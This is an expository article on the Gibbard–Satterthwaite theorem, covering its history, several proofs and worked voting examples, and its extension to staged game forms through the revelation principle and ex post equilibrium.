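# Strategy-proof social choice and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in games played in stages

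## The problem before 1973: honest voting and games played in rounds

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. The standard example is an election, but a committee choosing a site for a hospital or housemates dividing up rooms face the same questions. One of the field's central results is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved by the philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and independently by the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. It states that if a rule chooses among three or more outcomes and lets people rank them in any order, then either one person always decides or someone can sometimes get a better outcome by misreporting her preferences.

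The usual version of the theorem assumes that each person submits a single sealed report. Many real decisions happen in stages. Committees vote in rounds, legislatures vote on amendments before they vote on the bill, and bidders in an open auction hear each other's bids. Whether honesty is any safer in a decision with several stages depends on what the players know about one another and how far ahead they reason.

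### Two elections

Suppose five voters choose among three candidates, a, b and c, by plurality. Each votes for one candidate, the candidate with the most votes wins, and ties go to a. Two voters rank the candidates a b c, meaning a first and c last. Two rank them b a c, and one ranks them c b a. If all five vote for their favourites, a and b get two votes each, c gets one, and a wins on the tie-break. This is the worst outcome for the voter who favours c. If she had voted for b instead, b would have won by three votes to two.

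Voters in a three-way race can be tempted to vote dishonestly. Zeckhauser (1973), in *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality*, described a voter whose favourite has little support and who votes for the second choice to avoid wasting the vote. With only two candidates, majority rule removes this temptation, because a vote against one's favourite can only help the other candidate.

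Adding a second round removes the incentive to vote falsely in the five-voter election. In a two-round runoff, the two candidates with the most votes in round one advance, and a majority vote decides between them. If everyone votes honestly, c drops out, the fifth voter turns to b, and b wins by three to two. Under plurality, she could have got this result only by abandoning c. Nobody else can gain by a false vote either, because the two supporters of b already have their favourite, and neither of the two supporters of a can get a elected by changing her own vote.

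The repair does not carry over to other electorates. In one electorate of 17 voters, 6 rank a b c, 5 rank c a b, 4 rank b c a and 2 rank b a c. The table shows the count when everyone votes honestly and when one b c a voter votes for c in round one.

| | Round one | Round two | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 vote honestly | a 6, b 6, c 5 | a 11, b 6 | a |
| One b c a voter votes for c | a 6, b 5, c 6 | c 9, a 8 | c |

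That one voter ranks a last, so she gains by abandoning her favourite, b, in round one, much as the fifth voter did under plurality. But abandoning b can also hurt her. Suppose that of the other 16 voters, 8 rank a first, 4 rank b first and 4 rank c b a. If she votes for b, b reaches the second round and beats a by nine to eight. If she votes for c, b is eliminated in round one. Her best vote therefore depends on votes she has not seen.

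### The terms

Asking whether some other rule would do better means considering all rules at once, which requires a few general terms. Let there be n people and a finite set of outcomes. A *preference profile* is a list P = (P₁, …, Pₙ) of each person's ranking of the outcomes. In the first election the profile is (abc, abc, bac, bac, cba). A *social choice function* f assigns exactly one outcome, f(P), to every profile. The *domain* is the set of preferences people are allowed to have, and the universal domain contains all strict rankings (those without ties). Three outcomes allow six strict rankings, so five voters can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles, and a social choice function on the universal domain must assign a winner to each of them.

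The definition excludes chance. In Zeckhauser's example of a scheme in which voters can safely name their true favourite, everyone writes down a name, and a ballot drawn from a revolving drum decides the winner. The same ballots can give different winners, so the scheme is not a social choice function.

A social choice function is *strategy-proof* if nobody can ever get a preferred outcome by reporting a false ranking. In symbols, for every profile P, every person i and every ranking Q that i might report in place of Pᵢ, the outcome f(P) is either the same as f(Q, P₋ᵢ) or ranked higher in Pᵢ, where P₋ᵢ is the list of everyone else's rankings. A rule fails if even one voter could gain by misreporting at just one of the 7,776 profiles. Writers on voting call such a misreport manipulation, and Conitzer and Walsh (2016), in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use the word simply as a technical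 term.

Some rules pass this test trivially. A *dictatorial* rule always picks one fixed person's favourite among the possible outcomes. The dictator has no reason to lie, and nobody else's report affects the outcome. A constant rule, which always elects a, is also strategy-proof. So is a majority vote between a and b that ignores c, and this rule has no dictator. To exclude the last two, theorists require a rule to be *onto*, meaning that every outcome wins at some profile.

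Two conditions stronger than being onto will also matter. *Unanimity* requires that if everyone ranks the same outcome first, it wins. The *Pareto condition* requires that no outcome wins if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Its weak form excludes an outcome only if there is another that everyone strictly prefers. Under strict rankings the two forms are equivalent, since nobody is indifferent between two outcomes.

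On the universal domain the Pareto condition implies unanimity, because when everyone ranks x first, every other outcome is worse than x for all. Unanimity implies that the rule is onto, because each outcome wins when everyone puts it first. Neither converse holds. A rule that always picks the first voter's least favourite is onto, but it does so even when all voters share the same favourite. A rule that picks the common favourite when there is one, and c otherwise, respects unanimity. But if one voter ranks a b c and the other b a c, it elects c, although both prefer a. Under both rules a voter can gain by misreporting, so these examples don't settle whether a strategy-proof rule can be onto and still violate the Pareto condition.

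So far voters have only reported rankings. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, worked with a broader object, the *game form*, which specifies what each player may do and which outcome follows, but not the players' preferences. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, writes it as a function g from S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ to the set of outcomes, where Sᵢ is the set of strategies open to player i. A *staged game* is a game form in which players move in sequence or in rounds, as in the two-round runoff.

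In a staged game, a strategy is a *plan* that settles what a player does at every point where she might have to move. Consider a runoff among three candidates in which voters learn only who has survived round one. A voter chooses among three candidates in round one and between two in each of the three possible second rounds. Ignoring what she would do after first-round votes she did not cast, she has 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 plans. An honest voter would follow one of only six, one for each ranking of the candidates. The other 18 include voting for a in round one and against a in any second round, which makes sense for someone who hopes to give her favourite a weak opponent.

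A plan is *dominant* for a player if it does at least as well as any other plan, whatever the other players do. In the 17-voter runoff, the voter who ranks the candidates b, c, a has no dominant plan. Voting for b in the first round was a mistake in one of the two cases above, and voting for c was a mistake in the other. Voting for a in the first round isn't dominant either, because it can keep b out of a second round that b would have won.

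A game form does not specify which plan is honest. Vlek's account of Gibbard therefore adds, for each player i, a function σᵢ that assigns a plan to each ranking she might have. Together with the game form, these functions give a social choice function, f(P) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)). In the runoff, a voter following the honest σᵢ votes for her favourite and then for whichever of the two survivors she prefers. The resulting f selects a at the 17-voter profile.

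A social choice function f also makes the stages unnecessary. In a *direct mechanism*, everyone reports a ranking once, at the same time, and f turns the reports into an outcome. In the runoff, voters would hand in full rankings, and officials would use them to work out both rounds. The b c a voter can still get her way by handing in c b a, but she can no longer use the 18 plans that fit no ranking or change her mind between rounds.

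### How the suspicion arose

One of the oldest recorded cases of insincere voting involved a dispute over the number of rounds. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2018) retells how the Roman senate tried a murder case around 105 CE. One bloc wanted acquittal, one banishment and one death, and the first, led by Pliny the Younger, was slightly the largest. By custom the senate voted on guilt and then on the penalty, which would probably have ended in banishment. Pliny proposed a single vote among all three options, arguing that senators would then vote their true opinions. If they had, his bloc would have won narrowly, but the senators who wanted death anticipated this and voted for banishment.

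The remedies proposed for insincere voting were mostly moral. Ramon Llull, who worked on methods for electing church officials in the thirteenth century, recorded that voters had to swear an oath to vote sincerely. Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century method awards points by rank, told a critic, "My scheme is only intended for honest men". A century later, Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) complained that voters turned elections into "a game of skill", according to the textbook chapter *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*.

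The modern theory began with a different problem. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1950) asked whether methods of "amalgamating the tastes of many individuals" could be as consistent as one rational person's choices. He studied social welfare functions, which turn each profile into a ranking for the whole group and not just a winner. Pairwise majority voting gives the 17 voters above no such ranking, because their majority preferences form a cycle: a over b (11 to 6), b over c (12 to 5) and c over a (9 to 8).

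Arrow showed that the trouble is general. With at least two people and at least three alternatives, no social welfare function meets all four of the following conditions, as Salles gives them in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*. The function must accept every combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y. The group's ranking of x against y may depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. And there must be no dictator, meaning nobody whose every strict preference automatically becomes the group's. Salles notes that for three people and three alternatives, with ties allowed, this rules out more than 10<sup>2,400</sup> candidate functions.

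This theorem takes the individual rankings as given, so strategy plays no part in it. Arrow wrote in *Social Choice and Individual Values* that the study was "ignoring game aspects of the problem of social choice". Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) remark that Arrow mentioned strategic voting without analysing it.

The economist William Vickrey connected the two problems in *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* (1960). In a short section on strategic misrepresentation, he observed that social welfare functions are "immune to strategy" if they use only rankings, satisfy independence and are not perverse. A function is not perverse if an alternative never falls in the group's ranking because someone has moved it up in their own.

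To see why, suppose that the group ranking has no ties and its top alternative wins. Let honest reports elect x, and suppose a voter who prefers y to x could get y elected by lying. Her lie would then move y from below x to above x in the group ranking. By independence, this can happen only if she changes how she ranks x against y, so she must falsely report that she prefers x. But then moving x up in her ranking makes x lose to y, which the other condition forbids.

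This argument shows that independence and the absence of perversity are enough to make a rule strategy-proof. But by Arrow's theorem, with three or more alternatives, any rule that has both properties is either dictatorial or fails to respect unanimous preferences. A designer could still hope for a strategy-proof rule that lacks one of them. Vickrey conjectured that no such rule exists because strategy-proofness implies both properties. If he was right, Arrow's impossibility would carry over almost entirely to honest voting. Vlek presents Gibbard's result as confirming the conjecture.

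A year later the philosopher Michael Dummett and the voting theorist Robin Farquharson made the suspicion explicit. *Stability in voting* (Dummett and Farquharson, 1961) is mainly about a condition on voters' preferences under which a majority game has a stable outcome. But early in the article they wrote that "it seems unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which a strategic vote can never benefit the voter. Salles describes the conjecture as made in passing.

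Read literally, the sentence is too strong, because dictatorship, a constant rule and majority voting between two candidates are all procedures in which a false vote never helps. A correct version has to list the exceptions, and a proof has to show that there are no others. Neither Dummett and Farquharson nor Vickrey gave such a proof. Farquharson went on to study sophisticated voting, in which voters reason ahead about what the others will do in later rounds.

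The word "procedure" covers more than ballots. A staged game can publish the early votes before the later ones are cast, let those votes determine who moves next, and stop as soon as the outcome is settled. The two-round runoff uses very little of this freedom, so its failure with 17 voters is weak evidence about staged games in general. It leaves open whether a better-designed sequence of moves can do what a single ballot cannot.

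## The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, 1973–1975

For more than a decade, nobody proved what Vickrey, Dummett and Farquharson had suspected. Gibbard published a proof in July 1973. Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, traces Satterthwaite's 1975 article to a 1973 doctoral thesis.

Let A be a finite set of at least three outcomes, and let f be a social choice function on the universal domain of strict rankings of A. The theorem is that if f is onto, then f is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial.

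One half of the theorem is immediate, since dictatorial rules are strategy-proof. The other half excludes a very large number of rules. Two voters ranking three outcomes can produce 36 profiles, so there are 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, social choice functions. Exactly two of these are both onto and strategy-proof, the one that always chooses voter 1's favourite and the one that always chooses voter 2's.

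Satterthwaite's version requires only that at least three outcomes are possible, meaning that each of them wins at some profile, so f need not be onto. The difference is small, because a strategy-proof rule ignores how people rank the impossible outcomes. Suppose someone changes her ranking but keeps the possible outcomes in the same order, and the winner changes from x to y. Both x and y are possible, so her old and new rankings agree on which is better. If y is better, she gains by lying when the old ranking is her true one, and if x is better, she gains by lying when the new one is. We can therefore delete the impossible outcomes and apply the theorem to the rest. Then one person always gets her favourite among the possible outcomes. Satterthwaite called this a partial dictatorship when some outcomes can never win.

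### From strategy-proofness to the Pareto condition

The proof begins with a property called *monotonicity*, often named after the economist Eric Maskin. Suppose f elects x at some profile, and voters then change their rankings without anyone moving x below an outcome she used to rank under it. Monotonicity requires that x still wins. For example, if b wins, a voter who ranks a b c may switch to b a c or b c a without affecting the result, because c stays below b in all three rankings.

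Every strategy-proof rule is monotonic. Suppose x wins, and the rankings then change so that every outcome a person ranked below x stays below x. The rankings can be changed one person at a time. Suppose person i's change moves the winner from x to another outcome y. If i originally ranked y above x, she could have gained by falsely reporting the new ranking. If she originally ranked y below x, then y is still below x in her new ranking, and someone whose true ranking is the new one could gain by reporting the old one, which brings back x. Both cases contradict strategy-proofness, so x still wins after each change.

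On the universal domain, monotonicity also implies strategy-proofness, so the two conditions are equivalent. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) includes a short argument. Suppose f is monotonic, honest reports elect x, and person i could get y, which she prefers, by reporting Q. Suppose she instead reports her true ranking with y moved to the top. Changing her report from Q to this ranking moves nothing above y, so y wins. Changing it from her true ranking moves nothing new above x, because y was already there, so x wins. Since x and y cannot both win, f must be strategy-proof.

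If f is also onto, it satisfies unanimity. Take a profile at which everyone ranks a first. Since f is onto, a wins at some profile. Changing that profile to the unanimous one moves nothing above a in anyone's ranking, so by monotonicity a wins there too.

Unanimity and monotonicity together imply the Pareto condition. Suppose everyone prefers a to b, but b wins. Move a to the top of every ranking and leave the order of the other alternatives unchanged. Since a was already above b in every ranking, nothing new has risen above b, and monotonicity implies that b still wins. But everyone now ranks a first, so unanimity implies that a wins. This contradiction shows that b cannot win when everyone prefers a to b.

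None of these steps needs a third outcome. They also show that, on the universal domain of strict rankings, every strategy-proof rule that is onto satisfies the Pareto condition. A designer who requires strategy-proofness and three possible winners therefore gets the Pareto condition over those winners automatically. The Pareto condition over the whole set of outcomes requires the rule to be onto. For example, the constant rule that always elects a is strategy-proof and monotonic, but it elects a even when everyone prefers b.

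### How Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved it

Gibbard derived the result from Arrow's theorem. Since Arrow's theorem concerns group rankings, he had to build a group ranking out of winners. For every pair of outcomes x and y, he moved both to the top of everyone's ranking, kept each person's order between them, and applied f. By the Pareto condition the winner is x or y, and the group ranking places the winner above the loser.

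If f is onto and strategy-proof, the result satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators:

- The group ranking has no cycles. Move three outcomes x, y and z to the top together. One of them wins, say x. Returning z to the lower part of every ranking puts nothing new above x, so x still wins, and the group ranks x above y. By the same argument it ranks x above z. Among any three outcomes, then, one beats both of the others, which is impossible in a cycle.
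- If everyone prefers x to y, then everyone has x on top after the move, and x wins by unanimity.
- The order of x and y in the group ranking depends only on how individuals rank those two. If each person's order of x and y is the same at two profiles, monotonicity gives the same winner in both of the rearranged profiles.

By Arrow's theorem, some person dictates the group ranking, and she also dictates f. Suppose f elects x. Moving x and any other outcome y to the top of everyone's ranking puts nothing new above x, so x ranks above y in the group ranking. Since this holds for every y, x is at the top of the group ranking and therefore at the top of the dictator's.

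When a rule is not strategy-proof, the construction can produce a cycle, as it does for plurality. With two candidates at the top of every ballot, plurality is a majority vote between them, and in the 17-voter electorate these majority votes form a cycle. No strategy-proof onto rule can produce a cycle, so plurality is open to manipulation. This proof doesn't require finding a false vote that works.

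Gibbard proved the theorem for game forms in general and obtained the result about voting as a corollary. Satterthwaite's original proof did not use Arrow's theorem. As Eichinger reconstructs it, the argument is an induction on the number of voters and then on the number of outcomes. With three outcomes, the last voter can submit one of six rankings, so a rule for n + 1 voters consists of six rules for n voters, one for each ballot the last voter might cast. Each of the six must be strategy-proof, so by the induction hypothesis each is either a dictatorship or a rule under which some outcome never wins. The last step is to check which combinations of six such rules give the last voter no reason to lie.

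One type of combination fails when the last voter ranks x first, z second and y last, and everyone else ranks z first, y second and x last. An honest ballot from the last voter then produces y, the outcome she likes least, while the ballot x y z produces x. Satterthwaite discarded all such combinations and was left with 17 classes of rules, each containing only dictatorships and rules that exclude an outcome. The article refers to the thesis for many of the individual checks.

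Satterthwaite wrote the 1975 article after reading Gibbard's proof and added a second theorem, which shows that constructing a strategy-proof rule is equivalent to constructing a social welfare function that satisfies Arrow's conditions. Vickrey had conjectured something close to this. The result also gives a new justification for independence of irrelevant alternatives, the most disputed of Arrow's conditions, because anyone who wants honest voting over all rankings has to accept it.

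### Two voters

Later writers found shorter direct proofs. Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, singles out a technique that uses *option sets* and credits it to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg. The proof below applies the technique to two voters. Let f be onto and strategy-proof, and let voter 2 report the ranking P₂. The option set O(P₂) contains every outcome that voter 1 can then bring about by varying her own report:

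O(P₂) = { f(P₁, P₂) : P₁ is any strict ranking }.

Voter 2's report determines a menu of outcomes that voter 1 can bring about by varying her own report. If voter 1 reports honestly, she gets her favourite item on the menu, because otherwise she could gain by reporting a ranking that produces it. The menu always includes voter 2's favourite outcome, because it wins by unanimity if voter 1 also ranks it first.

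For example, take the rule that elects the common favourite if there is one and c otherwise. If voter 2 reports a b c, the menu is {a, c}, since voter 1 gets a by ranking it first and c otherwise. The proof shows that when a menu contains some but not all of the outcomes besides voter 2's favourite, somebody always has a reason to lie. Here, if voter 1 ranks b c a, the rule elects c, which is voter 2's last choice. Voter 2 would do better to rank b first, since b would then win.

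*Every menu contains either voter 2's favourite alone or all the outcomes.* This is trivially true with two outcomes. With three or more, suppose it fails for some report P₂, and let t be voter 2's favourite in P₂. The menu then includes some outcome x other than t and lacks some outcome z. Let P₂′ be P₂ with z moved up to second place.

1. The outcome z is not on the menu O(P₂′) either. Suppose voter 1 ranks z first and t second. Against P₂ she gets t, since z is not on the menu and t is. If voter 2 switches to P₂′, t stays at the top of voter 2's ranking, and by monotonicity t still wins. Had z been on the new menu, voter 1 would have got z.
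2. Now suppose voter 1 ranks z first and x second. Against P₂ she gets x. Against P₂′ she cannot get z, by step 1. She cannot get any outcome other than z and t, because both voters prefer z to it, and this is where the proof uses the Pareto condition. So she gets t.
3. Voter 2 can therefore gain by lying. If her true ranking is P₂ and voter 1 ranks z first and x second, an honest report produces x, and reporting P₂′ produces t, her favourite. This contradicts strategy-proofness.

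*The same case holds for every report of voter 2.* Suppose one report, P₂, gives voter 1 a menu containing only t, the top outcome of P₂, and another, Q₂, gives her the full menu. Then t must be last in Q₂. If some outcome w were below t in Q₂, voter 1 could have w as her favourite and would get it whenever voter 2 reported Q₂. A voter 2 with the true ranking Q₂ would then prefer to report P₂ and get t.

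Choose any outcome m other than t, and let R₂ be a ranking with m first, t second and everything else below. Because there are at least three outcomes, t is not last in R₂. The menu for R₂ is either full or contains only m. If it were full, the argument just given would put t last in R₂, which it is not. If it contained only m, the same argument applied to R₂ and Q₂ would put m last in Q₂, but t is last there. So P₂ and Q₂ cannot both exist.

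Either every menu contains only voter 2's favourite, which always wins, or every menu contains all the outcomes, and voter 1 always gets her favourite. So one of the two voters is a dictator.

Demuynck's *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* proves the two-voter result by comparing pairs of profiles instead of using menus. The third outcome is necessary at the corresponding point in the proof, to exclude a rule under which a wins whether voter 1 favours a and voter 2 favours b or the reverse.

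### More voters

Treating two voters as one extends the result to any number. The method is Sen's. Suppose the theorem holds for n − 1 voters, where n is at least three, and let f be an onto, strategy-proof rule for n voters. Give voters 1 and 2 a shared ballot, which defines a rule for n − 1 voters:

g(P₁, P₃, …, Pₙ) = f(P₁, P₁, P₃, …, Pₙ).

The rule g is onto because f satisfies unanimity. Voters 3 to n cannot gain by lying under g, since the same lie would work under f. Now suppose the shared voter's true ranking is P₁ and she reports Q. Under f, let voter 1 switch from P₁ to Q first, taking the winner from a to b, and then let voter 2 switch, taking it from b to c. Neither voter can gain by switching, so under P₁, a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c. Therefore a is at least as good as c, and the shared voter cannot gain by lying either.

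By assumption, g has a dictator. Suppose it is one of voters 3 to n, call him j, and let a be his favourite. Let b be the winner under f when voter 1 reports P₁ and voter 2 reports P₂. If both reported P₁, or both reported P₂, a would win, because j dictates g. Voter 1 could therefore switch from P₁ to P₂ and get a, so b must be at least as good as a according to P₁, since f is strategy-proof. If instead both voters' true ranking is P₁ and both report it, voter 2 could switch to P₂ and get b, so a must be at least as good as b according to P₁. Rankings are strict, so a and b are the same outcome. Hence j also always gets his favourite under f.

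The dictator of g may instead be the shared voter. Fixing the reports of voters 3 to n turns f into a rule for voters 1 and 2 alone. This rule is strategy-proof, and it is onto because the two voters get their common favourite whenever they submit the same ranking. By the two-voter result, one of these voters is its dictator.

It remains to show that the other voters' reports cannot affect which of the two is the dictator. If they could, some voter j could change the dictator from voter 1 to voter 2 by switching his report from Pⱼ to Qⱼ. Choose outcomes a and b such that j prefers a to b under Pⱼ, and let voter 1 rank b first and voter 2 rank a first. If j's true preference is Pⱼ and he reports it, b wins. If he reports Qⱼ instead, a wins, which he prefers, and this contradicts strategy-proofness. The same voter therefore dictates f at every profile, which completes the proof.

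Sen warns against starting this induction from a single voter, for whom the theorem is trivial. The last case uses the two-voter result, so that result needs its own proof. The textbook *Mechanism Design* also starts from two voters but merges everyone except voter 1 into a single voter. In *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited*, Svensson and Reffgen (2014) also prove the two-voter case before the general one.

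Nipkow (2009), in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the derivation of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem. Nipkow (2026), *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, documents the current code, which covers strict rankings, any finite number of voters and any finite or infinite set of three or more outcomes. Liang, in *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, checked Arrow's theorem in the proof assistant Lean, but not the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Computer checking matters more for some related results. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves an impossibility for rules that return a whole ranking, and the human-readable version of the proof takes more than 20 pages and over 3,000 applications of strategy-proofness.

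### Why each hypothesis is needed

Majority voting between two outcomes is strategy-proof and has no dictator, and the two-voter case shows where the proof fails. Suppose a wins unless both voters report that they prefer b. If voter 2 reports a, voter 1's menu is {a}, which contains only voter 2's favourite. If voter 2 reports b, the menu is {a, b}, which contains every outcome. The type of menu therefore depends on voter 2's report, which the proof rules out for three outcomes. This can happen here because a, the only item on the short menu, is last in the ranking that gives the full menu. With two outcomes, no ranking places a second without also placing it last, so the ranking R₂ does not exist.

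Adding a third outcome that the rule ignores still leaves only two possible outcomes. The proof fails earlier for the constant rule that always elects a. This rule violates unanimity, so every menu is {a}, even when voter 2's favourite is b. Both rules meet every other condition of the theorem, so the requirement of three possible outcomes cannot be dropped. Dictatorship cannot be removed from the conclusion, because a dictatorial rule satisfies every hypothesis.

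The universal domain also matters. Suppose the outcomes lie on a line and each voter is known to prefer the closer of any two outcomes on the same side of her favourite. Electing the median favourite is then strategy-proof for an odd number of voters. But the theorem also holds on some smaller domains. Sen observes that the direct proof requires only that voters be able to rank any two outcomes first and second, whereas proofs through Arrow's theorem rely on the full domain.

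The theorem also depends on excluding chance, since choosing the top option on a randomly drawn ballot gives voters no reason to misreport and has no fixed dictator. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) showed that every strategy-proof scheme that may use chance is a lottery over schemes, each of which either responds to only one voter or chooses from a fixed pair of outcomes.

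### What does not follow from the theorem

A rule counts as manipulable if a voter can gain by lying at even one profile of preferences, so the theorem does not show how often such opportunities arise, and they can be very rare. For example, with five voters and three outcomes, a rule could choose voter 1's favourite except when voter 1 reports a b c and the other four all report b c a, in which case b wins. This rule is onto and has no dictator, but a voter can gain by lying at only 9 of the 7,776 profiles. At the exceptional profile, voter 1 could report a c b and get a. At the other eight, voter 1 ranks a b c, three of the others rank b c a, and the remaining voter ranks b a c or c b a. That voter prefers b to a and can make b win by reporting b c a. A rule this close to dictatorship is a poor model for elections, but it shows that the theorem alone does not settle whether manipulation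 is a practical problem.

Voters also may not find the opportunities to manipulate that exist. In the 17-voter runoff, a voter who ranks the candidates b, c, a cannot tell whether abandoning b will help her unless she knows how the others are voting. Vlek notes that manipulability means only that nothing guarantees people cannot manipulate, not that they can always do so. Ignorance, integrity or stupidity may stop them, and Vlek quotes a commentator who calls this ignorance and stupidity "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". These obstacles are reassuring about large elections with secret ballots, but much less so about a committee of five whose members have worked together for years.

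Manipulation does not always make the result worse for the group. In the five-voter plurality election, honest voting elected a, although three of the five voters preferred b to a. When the supporter of c voted for b instead, the majority got the candidate it preferred. Any objection to manipulation in that election has to concern something other than the outcome, such as the advantage it gives to better-informed voters or the effort of working out how others will vote.

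## The theorem applied to games played in stages

A voter in a two-round runoff never submits a ranking, so a theorem about social choice functions does not apply to the runoff directly. Gibbard proved a more general theorem that does. He called a game form *straightforward* if every player has a dominant plan for every ranking she might hold. In any straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes, one player is a dictator, meaning that for each possible outcome she has a plan that brings it about whatever the others do.

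Miller (2007) points out in *Power in Game Forms* that by proving the result for all game forms, Gibbard avoided having to settle what counts as a voting procedure or an honest vote. This matters for staged games because the runoff has an obvious honest plan, but a game in which players bargain or veto each other's proposals may have none.

A staged game fits the definition of a game form because a plan for the whole game can count as one strategy. Suppose two voters choose among a, b and c. Voter 1 strikes out one outcome, and voter 2 hears which one and picks between the other two. Voter 1 has three plans. Voter 2 must plan a choice for each of the three possible strikes, so she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 plans. A table with 3 rows and 8 columns shows the outcome of every pair of plans. Vlek reports that Gibbard intended game forms to represent every chance-free procedure in which people's contingency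 plans determine the outcome.

Neither voter is a dictator in this game, since voter 2 cannot get an outcome that voter 1 strikes out, and voter 1 cannot choose between the two that remain. All three outcomes are possible, so Gibbard's theorem implies that at least one voter lacks a dominant plan for some preferences. Voter 2 always has one, which is to pick whichever remaining outcome she prefers. Voter 1 has none when she ranks a b c, because her best strike depends on voter 2's ranking. If voter 2 ranks b a c and picks accordingly, voter 1 should strike out b, which gets her a. If voter 2 ranks c b a, striking out b would get voter 1 c, so she should strike out c instead, which gets her b.

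### The revelation argument

The theorem for game forms follows from the theorem for social choice functions. The argument below turns any game with dominant plans into a single sealed report.

1. For each player i and each ranking Pᵢ, choose a plan σᵢ(Pᵢ) that is dominant for a player with that ranking. Let f(P) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)) be the outcome when everyone plays these plans.
2. Replace the game with the direct mechanism for f. Everyone reports a ranking, and officials play the game on the players' behalf, using σᵢ(Q) for a player i who reports Q. If player i's true ranking is Pᵢ, a false report Q only makes the officials play σᵢ(Q), which she could have played herself in the original game. Since σᵢ(Pᵢ) is dominant, it does at least as well as σᵢ(Q) against the plans the officials play for the others. So f is strategy-proof.
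3. Every possible outcome of the game is also possible under f. Suppose some list of plans produces x. Let everyone rank x first, and replace the plans on the list with dominant ones, one player at a time. No replacement can leave the player who switches worse off, and she was already getting her favourite, so x survives every switch. Hence f selects x at this profile.
4. If the game has at least three possible outcomes, then so does f. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, f always selects the favourite of one player, k, among them.
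5. Player k can also force any possible outcome x in the original game. Let her rank x first and play her dominant plan, and suppose the others could still bring about a different outcome y. Give each of them a ranking with y first, and replace their plans with dominant ones, one at a time. As in step 3, y survives. But now everyone is playing the plans that define f, and f selects x because k dictates it. This is a contradiction.

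Economists call steps 1 and 2 the revelation principle. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Gibbard with the first version. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, state it as a theorem about dominant strategies in general. Under strict rankings, the Pareto condition over the possible outcomes again follows from the strategy-proofness of f.

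A player may have several dominant plans for the same ranking. If rankings are strict, it doesn't matter which she plays, because each does at least as well as the others against any given plans of the other players, so they all lead to the same outcome. If rankings have ties, the choice can matter. Dasgupta and colleagues construct a two-player game in which every combination of dominant plans leads to an outcome the designer wants. In the corresponding direct mechanism, telling the truth is dominant for both players, but so is a particular lie. If both tell that lie, the outcome is one the designer did not want, and it violates the Pareto condition. The example did not worry Dasgupta and colleagues much, because they thought players might well tell the truth when lying gains them nothing.

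The converse of Gibbard's theorem is false. Consider a game in which voter 1 either names the outcome or passes. If she passes, voters 2 and 3 decide by Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, and ties go to the earlier letter in the alphabet. Voter 1 is a dictator, because she can force any outcome. Yet voter 2 may have no dominant plan. Suppose voter 2 ranks b a c and voter 1 passes:

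| Voter 3's ballot | Voter 2 submits b a c | Voter 2 submits b c a |
|---|---|---|
| a b c | a wins | b wins |
| c a b | a wins | c wins |

Against the ballot a b c, voter 2 gets her favourite only by submitting b c a, but against c a b that ballot elects her last choice. The converse holds for social choice functions but fails for game forms because dictatorship means something different in each. A dictatorial social choice function always selects the dictator's favourite, so nobody else's report matters. A dictator in a game form can force an outcome but may choose not to, and the outcome can then depend on what the other players do.

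The theorem does not cover staged games with chance moves, such as a draw to decide who speaks first, because the same plans can then lead to different outcomes. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, treated these games separately and reached the counterpart of the 1977 result for voting schemes with chance.

### Weaker than dominance

A dominant plan must be the best choice against every plan the others might adopt, including plans that make no sense for anybody. One could object that this is too much to ask of a staged game, and that a designer should be content if honesty is best when everyone else is honest too. Ex post equilibrium formalizes this weaker requirement. For each player i, a function σᵢ assigns a plan to each ranking she might have. These functions form an *ex post equilibrium* if, for every profile P, every player i and every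 plan s she might play instead, the outcome g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)) is at least as good for her as the outcome when she plays s and every other player j plays σⱼ(Pⱼ). In such an equilibrium, no player regrets her plan even after learning everyone's ranking.

The impossibility still holds. In step 2 of the revelation argument, a player who reported Q faced officials playing σⱼ(Pⱼ) for each of the other players, so the step did not need dominance against any other plans. Since σᵢ(Pᵢ) is a best reply to the plans σⱼ(Pⱼ), it does at least as well as σᵢ(Q), and f is strategy-proof. If f has at least three possible outcomes, it is therefore dictatorial.

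Steps 3 and 5 do not carry over, so the conclusion is about f, not the game. Suppose three voters cast sealed votes by plurality, and all three plan to vote for a whatever their preferences. No single voter can change the result, so this is an ex post equilibrium. The game has three possible outcomes and no dictator, but f is constant and elects a even when everyone prefers b. Under ex post equilibrium, the Pareto condition holds automatically only over the outcomes that the equilibrium can produce.

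The same vote can yield a dictator when the three voters vote in turn and in public. Suppose voter 1 votes for her favourite, and voters 2 and 3 plan to repeat her vote, whatever they think of it. Her choice always wins, so she cannot do better. Neither voter 2 nor voter 3 can change the result alone, because the other two votes agree. These plans are therefore an ex post equilibrium, and the resulting f always selects voter 1's favourite. The rules of the game do not give her this power, since voters 2 and 3 could together outvote her.

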